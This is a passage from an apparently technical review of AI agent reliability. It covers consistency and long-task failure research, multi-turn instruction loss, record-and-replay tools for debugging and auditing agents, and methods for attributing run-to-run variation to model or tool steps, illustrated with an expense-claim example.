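Their main finding is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability averages three scores: consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and predictability, which compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

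This result is partly due to how the study measures consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's average of 0.71, because it fails most tasks every time. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.81 to 0, although most users would prefer the agent with the higher success rate. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while agents improve, and pass^k would show the improvement more clearly. The same effect may help explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task.

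The overall score also combines measures that vary by very different amounts between agents. From the least to the most reliable agent, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, but predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84. About three quarters of the difference in overall reliability therefore comes from agents judging their own chances of success better, not from repeating their results more consistently.

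Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower an agent's consistency score. The Princeton team found that agents could look up GAIA's answers on other websites, and an agent that finds the answer in one run but not in the next will seem inconsistent. The team also found that a missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and failing a task on every run would count as perfect consistency. They fixed both problems for the final version.

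### Why long tasks fail more often

The simplest model of a long task has H steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, the whole task succeeds with probability r^H. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

Small improvements per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes half of its 69-step tasks, while one that succeeds at 99.9% completes half of its 693-step tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide this progress.

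Real agents can recover from errors, which the model does not include. A coding agent that breaks a function may see a test fail and repair the function. If the agent makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects 80% of its errors in time, 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and a 20-step task succeeds 96% of the time instead of 82%.

Steps are not independent either. Suppose an agent understands the task in 95% of runs and then makes no mistakes, but misunderstands it in the other 5% and gets only 80% of the steps right. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the errors are concentrated in a few runs, so about 95% of tasks succeed whether they have 20 steps or 100.

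The example shows that correlated errors make long tasks fail less often than the independent model predicts when the average success rate per step stays the same. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that correlated errors make them fail more often. Long tasks fail more often than predicted when the first error becomes more likely as a run goes on, for example because the later steps are harder. The harm from correlation comes after the first error, when an agent keeps making mistakes instead of recovering. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

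### Tests of longer tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the independent model in 10,664 runs on artificial tasks with up to 32 steps, such as keeping track of account balances. The runs used nine language models that were old or small by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The independent model's formula, r^H, fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of language model and task. In most of the rest, the success rate stayed high up to a certain task length and then dropped suddenly.

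In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links, so testing only that length would not have revealed that its success rate fell to 67% with eight links and 27% with 16. This decline was steeper than a constant success rate per link would produce, since a rate that gives 27% at 16 links would give only 72% at four.

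Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error rises during a run. But accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error were the same at every step, because agents rarely recovered from an error and the share of runs that had already gone wrong would therefore grow.

The same study tested whether long contexts cause the decline. When the agent received the full history, doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When it received a shortened history and a summary of the current state, doubling the number of steps cut the odds by half. Shortening the conversation to save money may therefore make a long task less reliable.

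Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 more realistic tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need. They ran each model three times on each task, with two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. The table gives the average success rate with the simpler scaffold and, for two of the fields, the average share of each task completed.

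| Time a person would need | Success rate | Share completed, software | Share completed, documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The difference between document and software tasks suggests that the number of steps matters more than the time a person would take. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

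Short tasks were a poor guide to performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 94.9% of the shortest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 on 93.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the longest tasks, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 66.7% and MiniMax M2.5 on 82.8%.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than the independent model predicts, but their results don't show this in general. They assume that tasks in the third group have four times as many steps as those in the first, so the predicted success rate on the third group is the first group's rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B did worse than this, achieving 22% against a predicted 33%, but eight of the ten models did better, including DeepSeek V3, with 85% against a predicted 74%. On the second group, about half did worse than predicted. The groups also contain different tasks, so some steps in the longer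 tasks may be harder.

They also report that the strongest models' results varied more between long tasks than between short ones, while the weakest models' results varied less. Most of this follows from the success rates. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For DeepSeek V3, it rises from 0.06 to 0.14 as the success rate falls from 93% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83% on the two longer ones. For a model that already fails most short tasks, the variance shrinks as the success rate approaches zero.

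The second scaffold gave the agent a notepad that stayed in its prompt throughout the run. On the longer tasks, the notepad didn't improve results for any of the ten models and worsened them for six, perhaps because writing and rereading notes used up steps and context.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short segments, and estimate that this would raise Qwen3 30B's success rate on the longest tasks from 34% to 76%. However, 76% is the chance of completing one segment, so the model would complete all four segments of a four-segment task only 33% of the time. Splitting helps if something checks each segment and restarts the ones that fail. With a perfect check and one retry per segment, the model would complete all four 79% of the time.

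### Instructions that arrive over several turns

A conversation can also be long because the user explains the task bit by bit. An employee might first ask for a dinner to be reimbursed, then mention that two people were there, and later say that one was a client. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) with 15 models and 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving math problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and a second model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran each conversation ten times, which made more than 200,000 conversations in all.

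Average performance fell from about 90% when models received the full instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. The relative loss, averaged over all models and tasks, was 39%. Performance fell even though models could answer several times during a conversation, which ended as soon as one answer was correct. Rewording explains little of the loss, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance. Performance dropped clearly even in conversations of two turns.

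Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. They call the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores its aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but they did it much less consistently.

The size of that increase depends partly on the measure. Four of the six kinds of task had only pass or fail results. With ten runs of such a task, unreliability is 100 if two to eight runs succeed, and close to zero otherwise. A model that drops from ten successes to eight therefore goes from the lowest possible unreliability to the highest. The more secure finding is that most failures came on instructions the same model completed in other runs.

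The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their earlier answers. In the dinner example, a model might assume a staff meal and still apply the €40 limit after the employee mentions the client. Lowering the temperature helped much less when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. For GPT-4o, a temperature of zero cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the full instruction, but with the instruction in pieces, unreliability stayed around 30 even when both the model and the simulated user were set to zero.

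Repeating the information helped more. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for the full instruction. Restating all the earlier pieces at every turn is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last, but it raised the score only to 65%.

Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

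Errors can also accumulate when every instruction is complete. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models carry out long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields, including program code and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The damage came from rare, severe errors rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction, so a user who checked only a few of the edits could easily have missed them.

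## Recording a run and replaying it

Debuggers could replay ordinary programs long before agents existed. Most of what a program does is deterministic, so a recorder only has to log events that can vary between runs, such as outside input or thread order. During replay, the program runs again and receives the logged events at the same points. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes this method as background to AgentRR, which reuses experience from recorded runs instead of reproducing them exactly.

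Recording and replaying runs suits agents because the scaffold is ordinary software. Once a recorder has logged the model outputs, tool results and other outside inputs, the scaffold's code can run again on the logged data and reach the same result.

### The algorithm

The recorder intercepts every call whose result could differ between runs. These include calls to the model, tools and network, readings of the clock and draws of random numbers. Each call goes through a function like this one:

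```
call(kind, request):
    key = (kind, normalize(request))
    if recording:
        result = make the real call
        append (key, result) to the log
        return result
    if replaying:
        entry = next unused entry in the log
        if there is no entry, or entry.key differs from key:
            stop and report a mismatch
        mark entry as used
        return entry.result
```

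The normalize function removes details that change in every run but don't matter, such as a random request ID. The log has to store errors too, because the agent may have reacted to them. If any entries are left unused at the end of a replay, the agent skipped a call or stopped early.

Suppose an engineer records the run that paid €80 for the dinner, and the scaffold generates a random reference number for each payment. The log has six entries:

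| Entry | Kind | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model | Read the receipt | Staff meal, two people, €92 |
| 2 | Tool | Look up the rule for staff meals | Up to €40 a head |
| 3 | Model | Decide what to pay | Pay €80 |
| 4 | Random number | New payment reference | 4817 |
| 5 | Tool | Pay €80, reference 4817 | €80 paid |
| 6 | Model | Write the notice | A message citing the €40 limit |

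In the replay, the scaffold starts with the same receipt. Its first request matches entry 1, so it receives "staff meal" without contacting the model. The scaffold's code then builds the request for the staff rule, which matches entry 2, and the replay continues this way to the notice. The payment tool never runs. Without entry 4, the scaffold would draw a new reference number, and its payment request would not match entry 5.

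The log also needs a description of the setup. Khatchadourian lists the model, prompt, tool definitions, output parser, stopping rule and state of the environment, and recommends recording both the sampling settings the program requested and those it sent.

### Where to intercept the calls

One option is to record network traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that places a proxy between the agent and the internet. The proxy can record an agent written in any programming language, without changes to its code. But AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk, points out that local document searches, memory access and tools inside the agent's own program may never send a network request.

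Another option is to hook into the libraries that agents use to call models. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that does this for several libraries, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It also records the underlying network requests, which it has to group by model call because a library that retries can send several requests for one call. Older versions didn't group the requests and counted model calls twice.

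Developers can also mark the calls themselves, as in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), by adding a one-line annotation to each function that calls a model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. This covers local operations, but a call that a developer forgets to mark will run live during replay without warning.

The clock and random numbers are easy to overlook when recording a run. The debugger agentrr logs every clock reading and random draw. ActiveGraph, the agent runtime described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), instead forbids the agent's code from using the clock or random numbers directly. The code must take the time from a logged event and new IDs from a repeatable generator. ActiveGraph doesn't check in advance that the code follows this rule, but its strict replay compares the new events with the recorded ones and reports the first difference.

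### Matching requests to recorded answers

The pseudocode matches calls by position, so the third call gets the third answer, provided the request is the same. This is safe but inflexible. If a developer changes the agent to look up the employee's earlier claims before the policy instead of after, the replay stops, even though the order of the two lookups doesn't matter. Matching by position without comparing the requests would be worse, because the agent would receive the policy when it requested the earlier claims. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) rejects fixed-order replay for this reason.

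Chronicle counts the calls to each function separately, so the second policy lookup gets the second recorded policy. Calls to different functions can therefore run in a different order from the recording. Chronicle stops if a function runs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect when calls to the same function change order. If the agent looks up the client and staff rules in the opposite order, each lookup could get the other's answer.

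Many systems instead look up the recorded answer using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request. ActiveGraph's hash covers all the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. The hash described in Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation for a program that coordinates agents, also covers the provider, temperature and token limit, so a request at temperature zero can't receive an answer recorded at 0.7.

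Matching requests by their hash fails if any part of the request changes from run to run. A timestamp in the prompt is enough to cause this, so replay tests for Reyn, an agent framework, fix the date at 1 January 2026. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a similar problem with the random IDs that OpenAI gives to tool calls. Docker's agent tool, cagent, normalizes these IDs before matching.

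Identical requests can get different answers. If the agent checks the department's remaining budget before and after the payment, a plain hash lookup can't tell the two requests apart. For repeated model requests, Bernstein keeps a queue of answers and returns them in the recorded order. The same approach would work for the budget checks as long as the agent still makes both. If a new version drops the first check, the remaining one will get the balance from before the payment.

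*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) solves this by including the preceding step's identity in the hash. That identity includes the one before it, so a match requires the same history. Dropping the first budget check would change the identity of every later step, and the replay would stop instead of returning the wrong balance. But a harmless change near the start also makes the rest of the recording unusable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* matches on the request and the session's simulated state, which can distinguish the two balances without fixing the order of the calls.

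Parallel tool calls may finish in a different order each time. The replayer can use a hash to find the right answer for each call, but if the scaffold adds answers to the conversation as they arrive, the next model request may differ from the recorded one. So either the recorder has to log the order of arrival or the scaffold has to sort the answers. Chronicle doesn't yet support parallel tool calls.

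### When there is no recorded answer

If a request has no recorded answer, the replay has departed from the original run. Bernstein then stops unless the developer has allowed live calls. Pollard's strict mode also stops, while its hybrid mode makes a live call and records the answer. ActiveGraph makes a live call by default and raises an error in strict mode.

Laminar, an agent debugger, replays recorded responses until a call has no match in the recording, then makes that call and all later ones live. Developers can also choose where the live calls begin. This lets them test a new continuation without repeating the earlier calls, but the outcome comes partly from the old run and partly from a new one.

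A replay that continues after a mismatch can hide the original problem. The developers' note *feat(cache): add LangGraph node-level Replay Guard for framework regression testing* describes a replay that took its model answers from a recording but actually compiled the code. On a machine that lacked some features of the original machine, the compiled code failed its check. The workflow moved to an error-handling step for which the recording had no model answer, and it retried silently until it reached its step limit. The developers now compare the main outputs of each step with the recording and stop at the first difference.

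Changing the prompt usually causes a miss, because the prompt is part of the request. If the engineer added "check for handwritten notes" to the system prompt for step 1, Bernstein would stop at the miss. Laminar leaves the system prompt out of its hash so that developers can edit it without losing the recording, and would therefore still return the recorded answer, "staff meal". The engineer could see how the later steps handle that answer, but would need a live call to find out whether the new prompt works.

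Docker recommends making a new recording when an agent's instructions change significantly. It also suggests recording an expensive model once and then trying 100 versions of the agent's configuration against that recording for free. These trials could reveal which configurations crash, but not which instructions produce the best answers, because the model never receives the new instructions.

### Side effects and secrets

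Replaying every call from the log is safe even for actions such as payments, because the real tools don't run. The risk comes from calls that the log doesn't cover. NovaFabric sorts the uncovered calls it intercepts into classes, such as read-only calls, calls that write data and calls with effects outside the system, and runs a call only if the user has allowed its class. It treats calls made through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, as having unknown effects.

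However, an ordinary Python function runs live unless the developer declares it as a tool. NovaFabric also reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. If the payment step were an undeclared function, replaying the dinner claim could pay the employee again. agrepl prevents this by blocking all outgoing network traffic, although that wouldn't stop a tool from deleting a local file. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for any destructive tool that runs live.

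The log can be wrong about side effects. Syed and Silaghi describe a tool that completes a payment just before the database fails, so the recorder can't save the result. The log then doesn't contain the payment, and the software can't determine whether repeating the call would be safe.

A complete log also contains any private information the agent handled, such as the employee's name and the receipt. Docker removes passwords and keys from request headers and describes the recordings as safe to store with the code. But the recordings keep the body of each request and response, so they can still contain personal data.

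NovaFabric searches its recordings for 18 kinds of keys and tokens and removes any it finds. The search misses passwords, database connection strings and personal data in general, so users have to turn on a separate masking tool to cover those. NovaFabric stores full prompts and model responses at every privacy level, including "minimal".

Removing data can make a replay impossible. NovaFabric keeps only a hash of the results from some tools at two of its four privacy levels, including the default. An auditor can check a copy of a result against the hash, but the replay software can't recover the result from it.

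### agrepl, cagent and NovaFabric

agrepl records a run when the developer puts "agrepl record" before the command that starts the agent. To replay it, agrepl runs the original command again without network access and answers its requests from a local file. The developer can share the file so that a colleague can reproduce the same failure on another machine. When comparing traffic, Mudasiru's tool separates meaningful differences in the network headers from noise.

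Docker's cagent saves each exchange with the model provider in a readable text file called a cassette. Docker's example is an agent that reviews a source file for security problems. The developer records one review, stores the cassette with the code and replays it in automated tests, which then need no network access or provider account. If someone later adds a security flaw to the file, the replay can't provide a review of the new code. A passing test means the agent's program still works with the old answers.

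NovaFabric offers five replay modes, but only two of them run the agent's code:

| Mode | Runs the code? | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic | No | Lets the user inspect the recording |
| Semantic | No | Scores the similarity of the recorded responses |
| Exact | No | Checks whether the run is eligible for an exact repeat |
| Mocked | Yes | Runs the command with recorded answers from models and MCP tools |
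| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | Does the same after changing one recorded model or tool result |

Some of these names are misleading. Semantic mode compares the wording of responses, not their meaning. Exact mode checks for a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call, but doesn't repeat the run. Intervention mode passes a changed model answer to the agent, but a changed tool result appears only in the new recording, so if the engineer replaced the staff rule with the client rule, the agent would still act on the staff rule.

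Mocked mode is closest to the algorithm above. It ends with an error if a call has no match or if recorded answers remain unused. Users can choose to continue with warnings, but some unsupported model calls then go to the real provider. Mocked mode also needs a command it can rerun, so it can't replay a recording made from inside a larger program.

### Measured fidelity and overhead

Mudasiru replayed five workloads a total of 250 times and reports a fidelity of 1.0, with a median time per step 98.3% lower than in the live runs. A two-second step would then take about 34 milliseconds. Repeated replays of one workload test almost the same thing, and five workloads without a failure support a success rate of only 55% or more across other workloads of the same kind, at one-sided 95% confidence. If the 250 replays were independent, they would support a rate of at least 98.8%.

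Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures 20 times each and found no differences, but they had replaced the language model with a deterministic stand-in. Syed and Silaghi checked 155 strict replays and found no calls to outside services. These tests show that the software returns what it stored. They provide little evidence about agents with many retries or parallel calls, and Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their three-step examples have neither.

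An earlier paper evaluated NovaFabric before its mocked mode could replay tool results. Seyedkazemi Ardebili leaves a new evaluation, especially of tool replay, to future work.

The measured fidelity also depends on what has to match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of reconstructing failed runs in AppWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated apps. The methods differed greatly in how often the printed output matched exactly. Most of the difference disappeared when the study compared database changes and the task checker's verdicts instead, so a replay can fail a strict text comparison and still reach the right final state. Two runs can also print the same text but differ in hidden state that a later step needs.

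Recording adds little time to each call. Chronicle takes about 23 microseconds per call to record in memory. In a test with a small model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation. NovaFabric adds about half a millisecond per call, plus a fixed overhead that averaged 4.56 seconds per run on a cloud server. For the dinner claim, this overhead would be more than a thousand times the time taken to record the five calls. Part of the overhead comes from loading model libraries that the agent may not use, and an optional setting prevents them from loading.

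### Using replay in regression tests

A regression test checks that a change to a program hasn't broken something that worked before or brought back an old fault. Replay makes such tests fast and free of model costs, but the code being tested still has to run. If the test takes every result from the log, including the payment tool's, it won't run a new safety check inside that tool.

Chawla and Koul solve this by replaying the calls up to the fault and running the later ones live with the new code. In one of their examples, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading tool treats the number as a quantity and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test sends the model's faulty request from the recording to the current version of the tool. The test fails if the tool makes the sale and passes if a new limit blocks it.

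This worked as intended on all six recorded failures, although Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and tests together. They then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests detected 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 altered details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected changes let the unsafe action through. A version of the tests that took every result from the recording detected none of the 192 changes.

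The 110 changes with no effect show the limit of a test based on one recording. For the dinner claim, the engineer could add a rule that sends any payment below the claimed amount to a person. Testing the rule with the recorded decision to pay €80 would confirm that it catches this mistake. But a different misreading, such as three diners instead of two, could lead to a full payment, which the rule wouldn't catch.

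### Using replay in an audit

An auditor can use a recording to check what the agent requested, what it received and what it did, provided nobody has altered the file. NovaFabric can sign its recordings so that later changes are detectable. Pollard links the steps in a chain of hashes, which detected all 1,470 deliberate changes in Syed and Silaghi's tests and raised no false alarms on 120 unaltered records. Someone has to keep the final hash elsewhere, because a person who controls the storage could otherwise replace both the record and the hash.

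A recording can be incomplete even if its signature is valid. If NovaFabric's recorder fails, the agent continues, and the number of missed calls is kept in a separate file. The model may also have worked from a different text than the one in the log, because some providers shorten long conversations on their own servers, according to Bernstein's documentation. Bernstein logs any notice of this that it receives, and also records when it cannot detect such changes.

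### Why replay can't measure a success rate

If a run correctly pays €92 on a dinner claim, replaying it a hundred times still gives only one success in one run, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is 0.025 to 1. Counting the replays as independent runs would wrongly narrow the interval to 0.96 to 1, which excludes the true rate of 0.76.

Sending the recorded requests to the model again provides new information, but it is a new experiment. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not claim that NovaFabric can exactly replay calls to a hosted model, because providers change their models over time. Even with an unchanged model, sampling can produce a different answer.

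This affects one of NovaFabric's test features, which compares a new run with an earlier recording and can reject a software change if the agent behaves differently. With a success rate of 0.76, two live runs of the unchanged expense workflow would have different outcomes 36% of the time, so a single difference is weak evidence that the software change caused it. NovaFabric has an optional statistical test for regressions, but the engineer still has to supply enough live runs.

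## Holding some steps fixed to find the source of variation

Live reruns show how much an agent's results vary, but not why. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions and scored every run with the same judge. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 criteria, and 15 to 28 criteria changed between met and unmet from one run to the next. In some runs, the agent read a company's filing for the wrong fiscal period. The model may have picked the wrong document, or a tool may have returned different documents, and live runs alone can't show which happened.

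To find the source, an engineer can freeze part of the workflow, repeat the rest and measure how much variation remains.

### The four conditions

The engineer can freeze the tool steps, the model steps, both or neither. For the expense claim, the four conditions work as follows.

| Condition | What can still vary | What a changed result means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything live | Model outputs and tool results | Any step may have caused it |
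| Tools frozen, model live | Model outputs | A model step came out differently, such as the reading of the receipt |
| Model outputs frozen, tools live | Tool results | The policy, the ledger or the tools' software has changed |
| Both frozen | Only what the log doesn't cover | The scaffold's code has changed, or the recorder missed something |

The fully live condition gives the success rate that users will experience. A rate measured with frozen tools applies only to the state the tools were in when the engineer froze them.

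When the tools are held fixed, the policy and the ledger start every run in the same state. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences it found came from the model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark with 541 such tools, attributes variation between runs to the agent's sampling. For a hosted model, batching and any changes to the service also contribute to the remaining variation.

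The engineer can instead freeze the model's outputs by sending the recorded requests to the live tools, using a test ledger, and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones. If the limit for staff meals has risen from €40 to €45, the lookup will show the change. But the payment will still be €80, because the run reuses the recorded decision. This condition detects changes in the tools but doesn't show whether they would change the outcome.

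Fixing the model's randomness instead of its outputs solves that problem, because the model can still respond to the new limit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that when the model, its random draws and the arithmetic are all fixed, a model step depends only on its inputs. Any difference between runs must then have started outside the model. The desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues came close to this design, and their results still varied. This design requires a deterministic server, which users of hosted models rarely have.

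Freezing both parts gives an ordinary replay. *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) describes a framework for scientific workflows that replays logged outputs and assumes that tools are deterministic given the same recorded inputs and environment. A replay can't test this assumption because it doesn't run the tools.

### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the state of the tools during the run. The law of total variance states that

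Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average variance between runs that share a tool state. The second is the variance of the success rate across tool states.

Suppose an agent uses a search index, and each run is equally likely to get snapshot A or snapshot B. The agent succeeds 90% of the time with A and 50% with B, so its overall success rate is 70% and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Holding the snapshot fixed gives a variance of 0.09 with A and 0.25 with B, an average of 0.17. Each snapshot's success rate is 0.2 away from the overall rate, so differences between the snapshots add 0.2² = 0.04. On average, about 81% of the variance remains when the snapshot is fixed, and the other 19% comes from differences between the snapshots.

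Freezing a single snapshot would give a misleading answer. With A, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.09, as if the index had caused more than half of it. With B, it rises to 0.25. The engineer needs several snapshots and at least two runs on each. As with tasks, one run on each of many snapshots would give a more precise average. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for rewritten versions of a code repository. But single runs wouldn't separate the two sources of variance.

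The index's 19% share can greatly understate its effect, because many runs often use the same snapshot. If each of 100 runs gets a random snapshot, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 percentage points. If all 100 share one snapshot, the standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.17/100), or 20 points. The engineer will then measure a rate near 90% or 50%, and more runs on the same snapshot won't bring it closer to 70%.

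### A measured split for a search index

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) describes an experiment much like this example. The system retrieves eight documents and answers a question in a single step. Ning kept the model, prompt and retrieval settings fixed and expanded the searchable web pages from one of seven parts of an index to all seven. With each version of the index, the model answered each of 400 questions twice from the same retrieved documents. Another model then judged whether the answers meant the same thing.

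Answers from different versions disagreed 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers from the same version. Expanding the index therefore added about 10 percentage points of disagreement. An engineer who collected only one answer per version would have attributed all 21.1% to the larger index. If each run were equally likely to use either version, two runs would disagree 16% of the time, and the index change would account for about a third of those disagreements.

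The system's accuracy, measured as the share of answers that matched the reference, fell by only 1.5 points, partly because some answers improved while others got worse. On 40 questions, the model gave the same answer twice with each index, but the answer differed between the two indexes. For one of these questions, it answered with a ship called the Devastator when using the small index and the Executor when using the large one.

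The split also depends on what counts as a different answer. When Ning compared wording instead of meaning, answers disagreed 81.2% of the time between index versions and 74.8% of the time within one version, so almost all the disagreement came from the model. The effect of the index was smaller on a second set of 200 questions. With another DeepSeek model on 100 of the original questions, the index added 8.75 percentage points of disagreement in meaning.

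Ning's system doesn't plan or choose tools, and Ning warns that the result is neither an estimate nor a lower bound for agents that do. Few experiments separate the two shares for multi-step agents. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation they found at temperature zero to inference engines and environments together. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the law of total variance to study methods that automatically improve agents, but combines decoding and environment randomness in one term. Mustahsan and colleagues mark both the agent and the environment as unquantified in their table of the sources of variation in agent tests.

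### When model and tool variation combine

In an agent, the model's and the environment's shares of the variation overlap because the model's output depends on earlier tool results, and the next tool result depends on what the model requests. *Belief-State Engine* formally expresses the probability of a trajectory as a product of model terms and environment terms, one pair for each step.

Suppose that in half of all runs, the policy lookup returns an outdated copy that lacks the €60 limit for client meals. The model reads the receipt correctly 80% of the time. Leaving other errors aside, the workflow pays the correct amount, €92, only if the model reads the receipt correctly and the lookup returns the current policy. The success rate is 40% and the variance is 0.24.

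The success rate is 80% with the current policy and zero with the old one, so the policy alone contributes 0.16 to the variance. The success rate is 50% when the model reads the receipt correctly and zero when it doesn't, so the reading alone contributes 0.04. The remaining 0.04 of the total 0.24 comes from the combination of the two, because the old policy changes the outcome only in runs where the model reads the receipt correctly.

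The variance is 0.08 with the tools frozen and 0.20 with the reading frozen, and both figures include this shared part. The model's share is therefore 33% in the first experiment and 17% in the second, so the engineer has to report which step they froze.

### Calls that the recording can't answer

A list of recorded answers fails as soon as the agent makes a request that wasn't recorded, so Khatchadourian recommends either a frozen environment or an explicit rule for handling such requests.

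Discarding runs with unmatched calls can badly bias the estimated success rate. Suppose the engineer records a run that correctly paid €92 on a dinner claim, then repeats the model steps. Any run that requests the staff rule or a different payment makes a call that isn't in the recording, so it is discarded. Only runs that pay €92 remain, and the success rate appears to be 100%. If the engineer instead records the run that wrongly paid €80, the success rate appears to be zero. The true rate is 76% in both cases.

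Counting unmatched runs as failures gives the right answer with the correct recording only because this claim has one valid series of tool calls. An agent that also checked the employee's earlier claims would fail the test even if it paid the right amount.

A resettable environment avoids unmatched calls by giving the agent working copies of the real tools. The engineer restores the policy database and ledger before each run, and the tools can handle any request they normally support. The copy introduces bias because it doesn't include later changes and may respond faster or fail less often than the live service.

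Two studies suggest that this bias can be small. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, compared a fixed set of documents with live web search for two models and found no obvious systematic bias. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared two dated snapshots of technical documentation. The later one still supported 202 of 203 questions, and the two snapshots' rankings of search systems were strongly correlated. But Ning's results show that individual answers can change even when the average barely does.

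A simulated tool uses a language model to produce the missing answers. *StableToolBench* (2024) stores responses from online services and simulates those it lacks. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a simulator on requests and responses from more than 7,000 services, and reports results comparable to those obtained with the real services. However, a simulator's answers can differ between runs, which adds variation to the part that the engineer meant to hold fixed. The answers can also be false. If the simulator has data only on the staff limit and returns €45 for clients, the agent will pay €90 and appear to have made the mistake itself. Storing each simulated answer would stop it from varying but wouldn't correct it.

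*Firefly* (2026) restricts what its simulator can invent. The simulator returns the stored answer if a call is identical to a stored one, has a model produce an answer from similar calls if not, and returns an error if nothing stored applies. It ranks similar calls from the known correct solution first, which could steer an agent toward the answer. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched that solution, while in failed runs 66.8% differed from it substantially. This suggests that the simulator rarely corrected agents that went wrong, but the same pattern would appear if it handled valid alternative approaches badly.

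Returning an error for every unmatched call is simpler and avoids made-up results. However, it penalizes agents for reasonable calls that aren't in the recording, and tests how they handle errors that the real tool wouldn't have produced. Making a live call instead mixes recorded results with new ones. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which replays coding agents' commands in new containers, warns against continuing after a mismatch. The conversation would then describe files that a different series of commands had produced, and the resulting score would be wrong but plausible.

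For the expense claim, a resettable policy database and ledger work best because they are small and easy to copy. An agent that searches the open web may need a simulator or a rule, and its results should include the share of calls that had no match.

### Clocks, live services and time limits

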